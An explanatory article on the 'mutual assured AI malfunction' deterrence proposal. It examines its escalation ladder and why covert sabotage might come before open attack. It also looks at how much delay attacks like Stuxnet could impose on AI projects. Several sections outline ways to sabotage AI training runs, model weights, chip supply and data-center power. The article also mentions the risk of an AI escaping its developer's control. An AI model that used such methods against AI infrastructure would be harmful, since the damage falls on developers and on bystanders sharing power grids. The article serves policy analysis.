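# Covert sabotage before open attack in the mutual assured AI malfunction proposal

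## The proposal and the deterrence terms it uses

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed system of deterrence between states developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Under it, a state that tries to dominate its rivals through AI has to expect those rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers.

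The "superintelligence" of the title means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. The other two, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, are nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other non-state groups) and competitiveness (using AI to strengthen the country's own military and economy). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use "maiming attack" for any attack on a rival's AI project, hidden or open. They also sketch an escalation ladder, a list of increasingly severe actions from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers.

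### Why a rival would intervene

In the paper's argument, a state that builds a superintelligence either keeps control of it or loses control. If it keeps control, it may gain a strategic monopoly, meaning complete dominance over its rivals, whose nuclear weapons no longer deter it. (The paper distinguishes this from "subnuclear dominance", a large lead that leaves the rivals' nuclear deterrent working.) If it loses control, the system threatens every state, including those that had no part in building it. Rivals face a threat to their survival in both cases, so they have reason to disable the project while they still can. The authors expect the leading state to hold back because it can foresee this response.

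If a state that builds superintelligence will either dominate its rivals or lose control of the AI, its promises do little to reassure them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that an American promise of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. Even a sincere promise offers no protection if the United States loses control of its AI.

Critics have mostly challenged the other branch. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Jacob Stokes argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level on a wide variety of tasks, would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which might sometimes prove unworkable. AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence, so his argument only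 partly counters the paper. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that dominance at any level of capability depends on the gap between leader and follower, and they estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a gap of months could still be decisive because of intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which many AIs design the next generation of AI rather than assist human researchers. In the paper's illustration, a developer builds one AI that can do the work of a top AI researcher and then makes 10,000 copies of it. If the copies speed up research even tenfold, a decade of progress fits into a year. A rival that reaches the same starting point six months later would then find the leader ahead by what used to be five years of progress. The tenfold figure is an assumption,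 and the size of the lead depends on it. With a twofold speedup, the same six months would put the leader only one year ahead.

Recursion would also make the developer more likely to lose control of the resulting AI, because humans would supervise very little of the work. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that even a state's allies would have grounds for alarm if it began a recursion.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states have the means to intervene as well as the motive, because frontier AI projects are hard to protect. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a state in an AI race would rather spend on getting ahead.

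### Acting before the project succeeds

The name MAIM is modelled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate devastatingly even after its enemy strikes first. Unlike MAD, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens action before a project succeeds, because a response would come too late once a rival had its strategic monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The original paper's wording is a little loose on this point, with "preventive sabotage" in the abstract and "retaliatory response" in the conclusion.

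The difference in timing changes what each side has to know. A nuclear launch is a discrete event that the defender can usually see, but under MAIM the defender has to judge where a research project is heading, perhaps months before it gets there. MAIM does not require everything that MAD does, however. Wildeford and Delaney object that a state might be unable to retaliate after a first strike on its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja are right to reject this objection because it assumes that the threat is one of retaliation. A state that has lost a data center to sabotage can still sabotage its rival's.

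Their ambitions for MAIM are also more modest than the nuclear parallel suggests. They want it to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that each can verify.

### Denial, punishment and red lines

Deterrence theorists distinguish deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that would outweigh the gains even if the act succeeded. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, gives an example of each in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Giving weapons to an ally so that it can resist an invasion is denial, and threatening the invader with economic sanctions is punishment.

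Sabotage that wrecks an AI project is deterrence by denial. The upper end of the paper's escalation ladder includes broader hostilities, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MIRI observes that MAIM becomes deterrence by punishment at that point.

How well denial deters depends on how reliably sabotage works. Let *G* be the value a state places on winning, *C* the cost of its project, and *p* the chance that sabotage stops it. A state that cares only about expected gains goes ahead whenever (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *C*. If it values winning at 100 times the cost of the project, sabotage has to succeed more than 99% of the time for denial alone to deter it. Real leaders may be more cautious, and MIRI allows that a risk-averse government might hold back at a lower chance of failure. But the proposal's account of the stakes makes *G* enormous, which makes deterrence by denial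 harder.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, raise a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI program, and so does a state that defies the threat and is attacked, so a state might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that even a state determined to race would have to divert resources into protecting itself, and that threats aimed at the riskiest methods, above all recursion, would push it toward safer ones. Slowing and steering a rival in this way falls short of deterring it.

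Any threat of this kind also needs a red line, the act by a rival that is meant to trigger a response. MIRI gives the example of Taiwan, where American policy is deliberately ambiguous but the implicit red line is a large-scale Chinese attack on the island. For MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues' main example is an intelligence recursion, though critics dispute whether outsiders could tell when one had begun. The proposal also calls for each side's readiness to maim to be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows about it, knows that the other knows, and so on, because readiness that only the potential saboteur knows about deters nobody.

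### Hidden, unclaimed and acknowledged attacks

An attacker can reveal more or less of what it did. In a hidden attack, the victim may not realize it was attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program while the machines appeared to be failing on their own. In a visible but unclaimed attack, the victim knows it was attacked and may have a good idea who did it, but nobody has taken responsibility. In an acknowledged attack, the attacker takes responsibility, as the United States did when it bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

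The terms "covert" and "overt" can overlap. In covert sabotage, the attacker tries to hide who caused the damage, and sometimes that any damage occurred. An overt attack is one that the victim can plainly see is an attack, whether or not anyone admits to it. A brick thrown through a window by someone who stays hidden fits both definitions. Whether the victim recognizes an attack matters for deterrence, because a victim who sees one and guesses who did it learns something about the attacker's resolve, while a victim who blames faulty equipment does not.

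Wildeford and Delaney count the difficulty of attribution, or finding out who carried out an attack, among MAIM's weaknesses. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a state that expects somebody to sabotage its project has a reason to hold back, whoever the saboteur is. This argument works for the general risk of sabotage, but less well if the saboteur wants something in particular, such as an inspection or a halt to one training run (the long computation that produces an AI model), since the victim then needs to know whose demand to meet.

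### A forecast and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a descriptive claim and a normative one. The descriptive claim, argued under the heading "MAIM Is the Default", is that states will threaten and sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects. The normative claim is that states should keep this arrangement stable, for instance by clarifying the escalation ladder, building data centers away from cities and letting rivals see more of what they are doing. In an appendix, the paper denies advocating attacks. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurs the two claims, and a defender of the paper, commenting beneath their essay, conceded that the distinction "could have been clearer".

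Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, breaks the descriptive claim into three premises and gives a personal probability for each, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur:

- China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- Given that, China mounts attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
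- Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplied together, these probabilities, which are one analyst's judgment, come to about 25%. The first two premises give a 42% chance of serious sabotage. In two fifths of those cases, or about 17% overall, the United States does not back down, a worrying outcome that the 25% total does not show.

Others find the forecast more plausible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a regime of threatened sabotage that "may be a default". For the regime to be stable, each side would need enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to disrupt them. States can increase both, and the normative claim is that they should.

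States' inaction so far is some evidence against the forecast. In April 2025, MIRI asked why nobody could yet observe threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, beyond export controls. A defender can answer that no project had come close enough to the line to provoke sabotage, and that successful hidden sabotage would be hard to observe. Still, in August 2026 CNAS was recommending that American policymakers hold an exercise to work out when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. Secret plans may exist, but a readiness to sabotage rival AI projects was evidently not yet common knowledge.

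What counts as a reply to a critic depends on which claim the critic is addressing. Wildeford and Delaney address only the forecast. MIRI mainly asks whether the proposed regime would be effective and stable. Hendrycks and Khoja often respond that the dangers critics describe come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is a fair defense of the forecast, but to defend the recommendation they also have to show that their measures make the race less dangerous.

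### Three objections to beginning with hidden sabotage

Hidden sabotage may be too weak a signal. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if other communication fails, early escalations can themselves show a rival that it has crossed a line. But the rival has to notice them, and the better an attacker hides the damage, the more likely the rival is to treat it as a technical fault, repair it and carry on.

A state considering covert sabotage also has trouble verifying whether an attack is warranted and, afterwards, whether it worked. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The opposite error is to miss a new model design and do nothing until it is too late. A state that attacks in secret must then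 find out, also in secret, whether the project has stopped.

The covert stage may soon give way to open conflict. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what happens as surveillance improves and AI projects become resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". The covert stage could also end early if each side fears that the other will strike and decides to strike first. Stokes is less pessimistic about cyberattacks. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a passage from the CNAS report in which Stokes suggests that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

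## The rungs of the ladder and why the hidden ones come first

The example escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* has five rungs: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattack, kinetic attack (physical destruction by missiles, drones, bombs or similar weapons) and broader hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues name typical targets for most of them. The kind of damage mainly determines what the victim would notice and could repair.

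| Rung | Target | What the victim notices | What the victim can recover | Threshold to the next rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Information about a rival's AI projects | Nothing, unless it catches the spies | Nothing needs repair, but the spies keep what they learned | The attacker interferes with the project or takes the model itself |
| Covert sabotage | Model weights, training data, the training process, chip factories | Poor results, or faults that look accidental | Developers can repeat work or return to an earlier saved copy, but a thief keeps any weights it took | The victim can plainly see that it is under attack |
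| Overt cyberattack | Data center cooling, nearby power plants | A sudden and obviously deliberate stoppage | Operators can restore systems and replace broken equipment | The attacker turns to missiles, bombs or similar weapons |
| Kinetic attack | Data centers | Physical destruction | Owners can rebuild and buy new chips at great expense, but deaths are permanent | The attacker goes after targets unrelated to AI |
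| Broader hostilities | Assets unrelated to AI | An open conflict | Perhaps very little, depending on how far the conflict goes | None |

### What each rung involves

Espionage comes first because an attacker has to know what to target. Hendrycks and Khoja expect intelligence agencies to spy on rival AI projects routinely, since their job is to watch rivals' technology even when the stakes are low. They also expect military cyber units to routinely prepare attacks on data centers. Carrying out sabotage is therefore the first step that would need a new political decision.

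The attacker can see this threshold more easily than the victim can. A company that finds an intruder in its network may not know whether the intruder came to read documents, copy a model or corrupt one.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe covert sabotage by insiders, some of them blackmailed, who tamper with model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model), training data or chip factories. Hackers might also degrade the training process so that the finished AI performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues treat Stuxnet as the example to follow. They point out that training runs are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, so a disappointing result does not by itself reveal an attack.

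An overt cyberattack lacks this cover but has a more direct effect. It might disable a data center's cooling or the power plant that supplies the center. Depending on the plant, the harm could spread to homes and hospitals on the same grid.

Hendrycks and colleagues say only that some leaders might consider kinetic attacks, reasoning that it would be worse to let one actor risk dominating or destroying the world. Delaney notes that China does not seem able to launch a long-range missile that the United States would know to be non-nuclear. While the missile was in flight, the United States might mistake a limited strike on a data center for the start of a nuclear war.

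Delaney's list of possible attacks, in rising order of severity, differs from the paper's. It puts unattributed sabotage of data centers, which could include blowing them up, just above cyberattacks, followed by frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers, conventional missile strikes, and two ways of using nuclear weapons. An explosion that nobody claims doesn't clearly fit any of the paper's five rungs, because it is as physical as a missile strike but can be denied like a cyberattack. The paper's ladder combines at least three scales (how visible the attack is, what weapon the attacker uses, and whether the target has anything to do with AI), and an attack can be high on one and low on another.

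### Theft as a form of sabotage

The ladder figure in *Superintelligence Strategy* counts the theft of model weights as covert sabotage. This seems odd at first, because the victim still has its model and can keep training the next one.

In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, Adam Khoja called theft "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it narrows the gap between the two countries' AI. This makes sense for a state that fears domination, but theft does much less for a state that fears loss of control, since the dangerous project continues and a second country now has a copy of what it produced.

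Theft could also make the rest of the ladder unnecessary. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Delaney suggests that if China could keep stealing models well into an intelligence recursion, the United States might never gain a large lead and China would have no need to attack. But he adds that China has less computing power and might fall behind even with the same models. In that case, theft would delay the American lead, but China would still have a motive for sabotage.

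### Reasons for starting low

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer hidden methods largely for diplomatic reasons. Some cyberattacks leave the victim little evidence, so a state can disrupt a threatening project with "minimal diplomatic fallout". Hendrycks and Khoja later added that escalating step by step shows the attacker's willingness to go further.

MIRI, which is otherwise critical of the proposal, gives two more reasons. A gradual approach gives the rival a chance to back down before the damage becomes severe. It also lets an attacker that does not know how well the milder methods work try them before deciding whether it needs harsher ones. MIRI suggests, more tentatively, that the early steps might make later threats believable. A government that doubts its rival would ever fire missiles at a data center may doubt it less after a series of smaller attacks.

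Delaney argues that if China began with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, the two governments could still negotiate before an all-out war. Delaney adds that states have grown used to cyberattacks on one another, whereas a missile strike on a civilian AI project would break sharply with accepted conduct. This makes the lower rungs easier for a government to order and for its rival to tolerate.

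Corrupting a training run is also less likely to kill people than bombing the building that houses it, but this advantage plays little part in the explicit case for covert sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues express concern about bystanders mainly in their advice on where to build data centers.

More of these reasons favor starting with mild attacks than favor starting with hidden ones. The diplomatic reason favors secrecy, because a victim that suspects nothing has nothing to complain about. But if the only purpose were to give the rival a chance to back down, a small, open cyberattack would work better than a hidden one. Custom favors cyberattacks whether or not the victim notices them.

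MIRI's point about testing the milder methods first depends on how much time the attacker has. Suppose an open strike would bring the attacker losses of *K* from retaliation and diplomatic damage, while a covert attempt would bring losses of *c* and succeed with probability *q*. Suppose too that the strike always works and that the attacker will resort to it if the covert attempt fails. Striking at once brings losses of *K*. Starting covertly brings average losses of *c* + (1 − *q*) × *K*, which is lower whenever *c* is less than *q* × *K*. If *K* is 100, *c* is 5 and *q* is only 20%, starting covertly reduces the average loss from 100 to 85, even though the covert attempt will probably fail.

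The calculation changes if the rival might finish its project while the attacker is still experimenting. Let *r* be the chance of this and *L* the loss it would bring. Starting covertly is then better only if *c* + *r* × *L* is less than *q* × *K*. If *L* is 10,000, or 100 times the loss from a strike, a delay that gives the rival more than about a 0.15% chance of finishing makes an immediate strike the better choice. These numbers are illustrative, but given the stakes in the proposal, *L* has to be very large. Starting low therefore makes most sense for a state that acts early. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for at least part of the climb.

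### Keeping the lower rungs available

A state without good cyberattack options may have to choose between doing nothing and using force. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore advise states to build up their ability to disable threatening AI projects by cyberattack. In the calculation above, this raises *q*, the chance that the covert attempt succeeds, which strengthens the case for trying it first.

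Whether such attacks succeed also depends on the defender. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which announced the paper, Hendrycks (2025) recommended that AI developers concentrate on security against terrorists and insiders. He called security against a superpower a "remarkably daunting task" and arguably much less crucial. Delaney connects this to the ladder, reasoning that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker defenses would let rivals see what the companies were doing and keep cyberattacks effective, so rivals would have less need of missiles.

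This is a lot to ask of a government, because defenses weak enough to let a rival disrupt a project are probably weak enough to let it steal the model as well. Khoja's argument implies that theft might even be stabilizing, because it narrows the gap, but the country that paid for the model is unlikely to agree.

The proposal's other precaution, which concerns the upper rungs, is to build AI data centers in remote places. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, described this as a way to minimize collateral damage. Delaney would also keep data centers separate from critical civilian and military infrastructure, to save lives and lower the risk of escalation. Separation might also help in an overt cyberattack. If a data center has its own power plant, an attacker can cut its electricity without blacking out a city.

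Remote siting also gives a state less reason to try covert sabotage first. If fewer people would die in a strike, the attacker can expect a milder response, so *K* falls. In the earlier example, halving *K* from 100 to 50 reduces the benefit of the covert attempt from 20 to 10, while its downside stays at 5. Remote siting would therefore make a strike less harmful but somewhat easier to order. It may still be good advice on balance, particularly if *q* is rising at the same time.

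### How firm the sequence is

Hendrycks and colleagues present the ladder as an example and do not claim that every crisis must pass through each rung. Each step up depends on the previous one falling short. Competitors may turn to overt cyberattacks "when subtlety proves too constraining", and some leaders may consider kinetic attacks "should these measures falter". Even then, they describe kinetic attacks as "likely unnecessary", so they evidently expect states to rely mostly on the lower rungs.

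The paper recommends that states have cyberattack options, but its authors deny advocating attacks. Data Center Dynamics went further and read it as recommending that would-be saboteurs try "the cyber route" first. That reading is understandable, since a reader who learns that cyberattacks bring little diplomatic fallout and that states should acquire more options for them will probably conclude that states should use those options before anything else.

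Some states might skip most of the ladder if they could no longer use its lower rungs. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

Other descriptions of the same idea have fewer steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions cyberattacks, model poisoning (tampering with a model) and, in more extreme cases, the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. The list runs from milder to harsher attacks but doesn't separate hidden ones from open ones. Some enforcement plans have no ladder. MIRI cites a 2023 *TIME* article in which its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Everyone would know the rule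 in advance under such a treaty, whereas in MAIM the early rungs may have to convey it.

The victim does not have to follow the sequence either. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American government declared in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar statements by American generals about attacks on critical infrastructure as proof that a vague threat can deter. But the paper's examples of overt cyberattacks include attacks on power plants. An attacker may place such an attack in the middle of the ladder while the victim places it near the top.

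### Kahn's ladder

The image of an escalation ladder comes mainly from Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist. His book *On Escalation* (1965) describes 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" to uncontrolled nuclear war. Kahn separated groups of rungs with thresholds, such as the first use of nuclear weapons and the first attack on a superpower's homeland.

Kahn used his rungs to think through a crisis by showing how many options lay between a diplomatic quarrel and all-out war, and where both sides might find a natural place to stop. They were not a forecast, since a crisis could skip rungs, stay on one for a long time or move back down. Hendrycks and colleagues mention Kahn only for the phrase "thinking about the unthinkable", but their ladder, like his, offers a range of options instead of a fixed program.

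Kahn's ladder describes a contest in which both sides escalate while watching each other, whereas the MAIM ladder covers only the saboteur's possible moves and omits the victim's countermoves.

During the Cold War, both superpowers would have known at once if anyone had used a nuclear weapon, which is part of what made that threshold a plausible place to stop. The threshold between covert sabotage and an overt attack depends instead on what the victim has worked out, which the attacker may not know. A state could move up a rung without deciding to, because it believed its sabotage was still secret when the rival had already found the damage and was discussing how to respond.

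### Carrying out sabotage or threatening it

Hendrycks and colleagues changed an important phrase within days of announcing the proposal. In the executive summary that Hendrycks posted on March 5, 2025, states trying to secure their own survival "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the versions of the paper dated March 7 and April 14, they may *threaten* to do so. In the abstract of both versions, however, a bid for dominance still "is met with preventive sabotage".

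Later summaries from the same circle also vary on whether states only threaten sabotage or carry it out. In the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, rivals might do either. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's advocacy arm, restates the abstract to say that a bid for dominance is met with "the threat of preventive sabotage". In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja also described states as threatening to act.

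Deterrence works through threats, and a state whose threat succeeds never has to carry it out. A state that wrecks its rival's training run may have protected itself, but by prevention, after deterrence failed or before anyone tried it. Someone who expects states to sabotage one another's projects is therefore predicting a series of attacks, while someone who expects threats of sabotage to work is predicting restraint.

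Repeated sabotage would support the prediction in the March 5 wording and count against the hope that threats alone are enough. A long period without sabotage would count against that prediction, but it could mean either that threats were working or that nobody had made any. To tell which, an observer would have to look for the threats themselves and for projects that governments had held back because of them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* allows that states might climb the ladder by carrying out sabotage, or that the threat alone might lead them to police themselves.

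In Hendrycks and Khoja's account of gradual escalation, an attacker carries out a mild form of sabotage partly to make its threat of a harsher form believable. This low-rung attack shows that earlier warnings failed, but it can still support deterrence without stopping the project, provided the rival understands that harsher sabotage may follow.

Secrecy helps an attacker that only wants to stop a project, because a developer that does not suspect sabotage will not look for the saboteur. Such an attack succeeds if it causes enough delay, even if the rival never learns why its model failed. An attacker that wants to deter its rival can keep its methods secret, but its readiness to use them has to be common knowledge.

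## How much hidden sabotage can delay an AI project

How much delay an attacker needs depends on what it fears. If it fears domination by its rival, it needs enough time to catch up. For China, that would be about six months, based on Wildeford and Delaney's estimate of the American lead. If it fears that its rival will lose control of an AI, catching up does not help, and the delay has to last until the rival changes course or learns to build the system safely. A single short interruption is not enough in either case.

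### Stuxnet at Natanz

The MAIM proposal's precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm developed by the United States and Israel that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. The centrifuges spun uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in reactor fuel and, at higher concentrations, in bombs. According to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), President George W. Bush asked his staff for an alternative to supporting an Israeli airstrike or continuing negotiations that might fail. Planning and simulations then took several years.

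*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Ralph Langner, 2013) identifies two different attacks in the Stuxnet code. The first raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges to wear out their rotors early. It was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). While the attack ran, operators in the control room saw a recording of normal readings. The attackers could have wrecked hundreds of machines at once, but Langner thinks they held back because Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily.

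The second attack, introduced in 2009, changed the centrifuges' speed about once a month. It was simpler and easier to spot, and a Belarusian antivirus company found it in 2010. Langner suggests that without that discovery, people might never have recognized the first version, even though someone had submitted a sample to a public virus-scanning service in 2007.

Many retellings, including Aanonsen's, say that recorded readings also hid the changes in speed. Langner found recorded readings only in the pressure attack. During the speed attack, the plant's own control program was suspended, so any display of rotor speed would have kept showing the last normal value.

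Sabotage was also unusually easy to hide at Natanz. Iran's centrifuges were an obsolete design that broke often, and Iran had built the plant to keep running when they broke. Aanonsen reports that managers at Natanz blamed the damage on human error.

### Checking the 11% figure

MIRI argues that even a successful attack of this kind has limited reach, since Stuxnet "likely only affected 11% of the centrifuges it could have". This is consistent with *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, in which Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) inferred that Iran had replaced about 1,000 broken centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, soon after the number at the plant peaked at 8,692. Langner's consultancy, the Langner Group, cites the more exact figure of 984, which is six cascades (linked groups) of 164 centrifuges each, or 11.3% of the peak.

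Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not publish a count of broken centrifuges. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010) records 8,610 centrifuges installed on January 29, 2010, of which 3,772 were in use. It adds that "a number of centrifuges" in 11 cascades had been disconnected, but doesn't give the number or the cause. Those cascades held up to 1,804 centrifuges.

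The number of centrifuges Stuxnet "could have" affected is harder to establish. Langner points out that nobody has published how many of the plant's controllers were infected. The visible damage was concentrated in one module of 2,952 centrifuges, and 984 is a third of that. So 11% is a reasonable estimate of the share of the whole plant that Iran lost, but it doesn't measure how well Stuxnet worked on the machines it reached.

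It is not certain that Stuxnet broke all the centrifuges. Albright and colleagues considered poor manufacturing as an alternative, though it would not explain why the machines took so long to fail. They also report that as many as 10% of these centrifuges could fail in an ordinary year. At that rate the plant would have lost about 870 a year without sabotage, but it seems to have lost more than that within a few months in late 2009.

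### How long Iran took to recover

Iran quickly replaced centrifuges after the Stuxnet cyberattack. *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011) describes surveillance footage of workers removing more than 10% of the centrifuges over six months, and then of hundreds of new ones arriving.

The damaged module took longer to recover. According to Albright and colleagues, 12 of its 18 cascades were enriching uranium in June 2009, but only six were that November. The IAEA (2010) still reported only six at the end of August 2010. By November 5, 2010, the cascades in use across the whole plant contained 4,816 centrifuges, about 1,000 more than in January, though some of these may have been idle.

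Meanwhile, the plant's average monthly production more than doubled. It made 1,808 kg of low-enriched uranium product between February 2007 and November 22, 2009, or about 55 kg a month. The IAEA (2010) verified that the total had reached 3,135 kg by October 17, 2010, which means Iran made another 1,327 kg in just under 11 months, or about 123 kg a month.

### The dispute over the delay

Estimates of Stuxnet's effect on Iran's nuclear program range from a delay of more than two years to a net speed-up. Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program* reports the high figure, which comes from Langner. He argues that slow damage delayed Iran longer than suddenly destroying every centrifuge would have, because Iran could mass-produce replacements but could not easily fix a problem it did not understand.

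By contrast, Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and suggests that the attack may have helped Iran overall. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes Jon Lindsay as saying that Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment temporarily, and adds that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013.

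Iran's stockpile might have grown faster without Stuxnet, so its growth does not rule out a delay. Albright and colleagues note that output stayed far below what the centrifuges should have achieved. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), sanctions also left Iran short of a special steel, so it could not replace broken machines indefinitely. But an estimate of a two-year delay depends on how fast Iran would otherwise have gone, which nobody knows. The inspection figures support the more modest conclusion that one module lost much of its capacity for most of a year while the program as a whole kept growing. The United States and Israel later attacked the program openly.

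The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues, in Aanonsen's summary, that improving a cyber operation's speed, intensity or control tends to weaken the others. The two versions of Stuxnet fit this pattern. The careful version stayed hidden for years but had no clearly measurable effect. The cruder version probably broke many more machines, but outsiders discovered it within about a year. A state trying to stop an intelligence recursion might have only months, so it would be under pressure to choose the cruder kind.

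### Returning to a saved copy

Unlike the operator of a broken centrifuge, a developer with a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier version of the model. MIRI argues that developers track a model's performance so closely during training that they would plausibly notice interference long before the run ended. They could then return to the last good copy. Developers already save such copies regularly because hardware often fails during long runs.

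Suppose a training run should take 100 days and an attacker corrupts it on day 40. The developer notices on day 55, investigates for five days, and restarts on day 60 from a copy saved just before the attack. The remaining 60 days of training end on day 120, so the attack delays the run by 20 days. The developer spent 15 of those days training a corrupted model and five investigating.

The loss grows if the developer notices later or does not know which copy to trust:

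| What the developer does | Run ends on day | Days lost |
|---|---|---|
| Notices on day 55 and returns to the copy from day 40 | 120 | 20 |
| Notices on day 55 but returns to day 20 to be safe | 140 | 40 |
| Notices on day 55, trusts no copy and starts again | 160 | 60 |
| Notices only on day 100 and returns to day 40 | 165 | 65 |

An attacker would therefore want the damage to go unnoticed for as long as possible. But serious damage tends to show up early, and damage mild enough to escape notice may leave the developer with a model that is only slightly worse. The proposal argues that unpredictable training results would help hide sabotage, which is partly right. Developers can follow a model's average performance from day to day, but MIRI itself says that they cannot predict how good the next model will be at a particular task, such as finding software vulnerabilities. An attack that weakened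 one such skill might pass for bad luck. But it would be a poor way to prevent superintelligence, because the developer would probably just train another model.

Saved copies don't help against damage to chips. MIRI thinks such an attack would also only slow a project down, because AI hardware varies in design and belongs to different organizations, and because operators could switch off the power before the damage spread very far. Natanz was an easier target in this respect, because it had thousands of centrifuges of the same design in one plant.

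Chip supply may be a better target. Hendrycks and Khoja claim that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A blockade would hardly be covert, but sabotage inside a chip factory might be. Such sabotage would delay the developer's next expansion more than its current training run, so the attacker would have to act well before a recursion began.

### Twenty days during a recursion

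A 20-day delay would matter much more if AI research had already become very fast. At the tenfold speedup in the proposal's illustration, the 20 days lost to the attack in the example would equal 200 days of progress at today's pace.

The speedup multiplies the leader's advantage by the same factor as the attacker's gain. A 20-day delay would reduce a six-month lead from five years of ordinary progress to nearly four and a half. The attacker would need about nine such delays to eliminate the lead, whatever the speedup.

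The figure of 200 days also assumes that all research stops while the developer repairs the run. In a recursion, thousands of AI researchers could continue other experiments, and some could help find the fault. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that large training runs might be relatively easy to sabotage, but that if a developer could reach a dangerous capability with a small amount of further training on an existing model, other states might get little warning and find the developer very hard to stop.

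A delay too short to close the gap could still help an attacker who had a use for the time. Twenty days might be enough to open negotiations or prepare a more forceful attack, but it would not be enough to build a competing data center.

### Repeated attacks and the cost of defense

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence altogether. One way is to keep imposing delays. If an attacker added 20 days to every 100-day run, its rival's project would move at five-sixths of its normal speed and do 20 months of work in two years. A tenfold speedup would become a little more than eightfold. In the exercises MIRI describes, sabotage likewise slowed AI development but never halted it.

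Jason Healey, whom Aanonsen contrasts with Maschmeyer, also argues that analysts should count the cumulative effect of repeated cyber operations. He says past operations may have looked weak because states were unwilling to risk more. Stuxnet may therefore not be an upper limit. A government that believed its survival was at stake could devote far more people and money to sabotage, and might care less about getting caught.

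But the attacker may not be able to repeat its success. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether the number of usable methods might fall to zero as attackers use them up and defenders improve. Iran, for example, changed the layout of its cascades over time in ways that, according to Langner, would have made Stuxnet's pressure attack useless.

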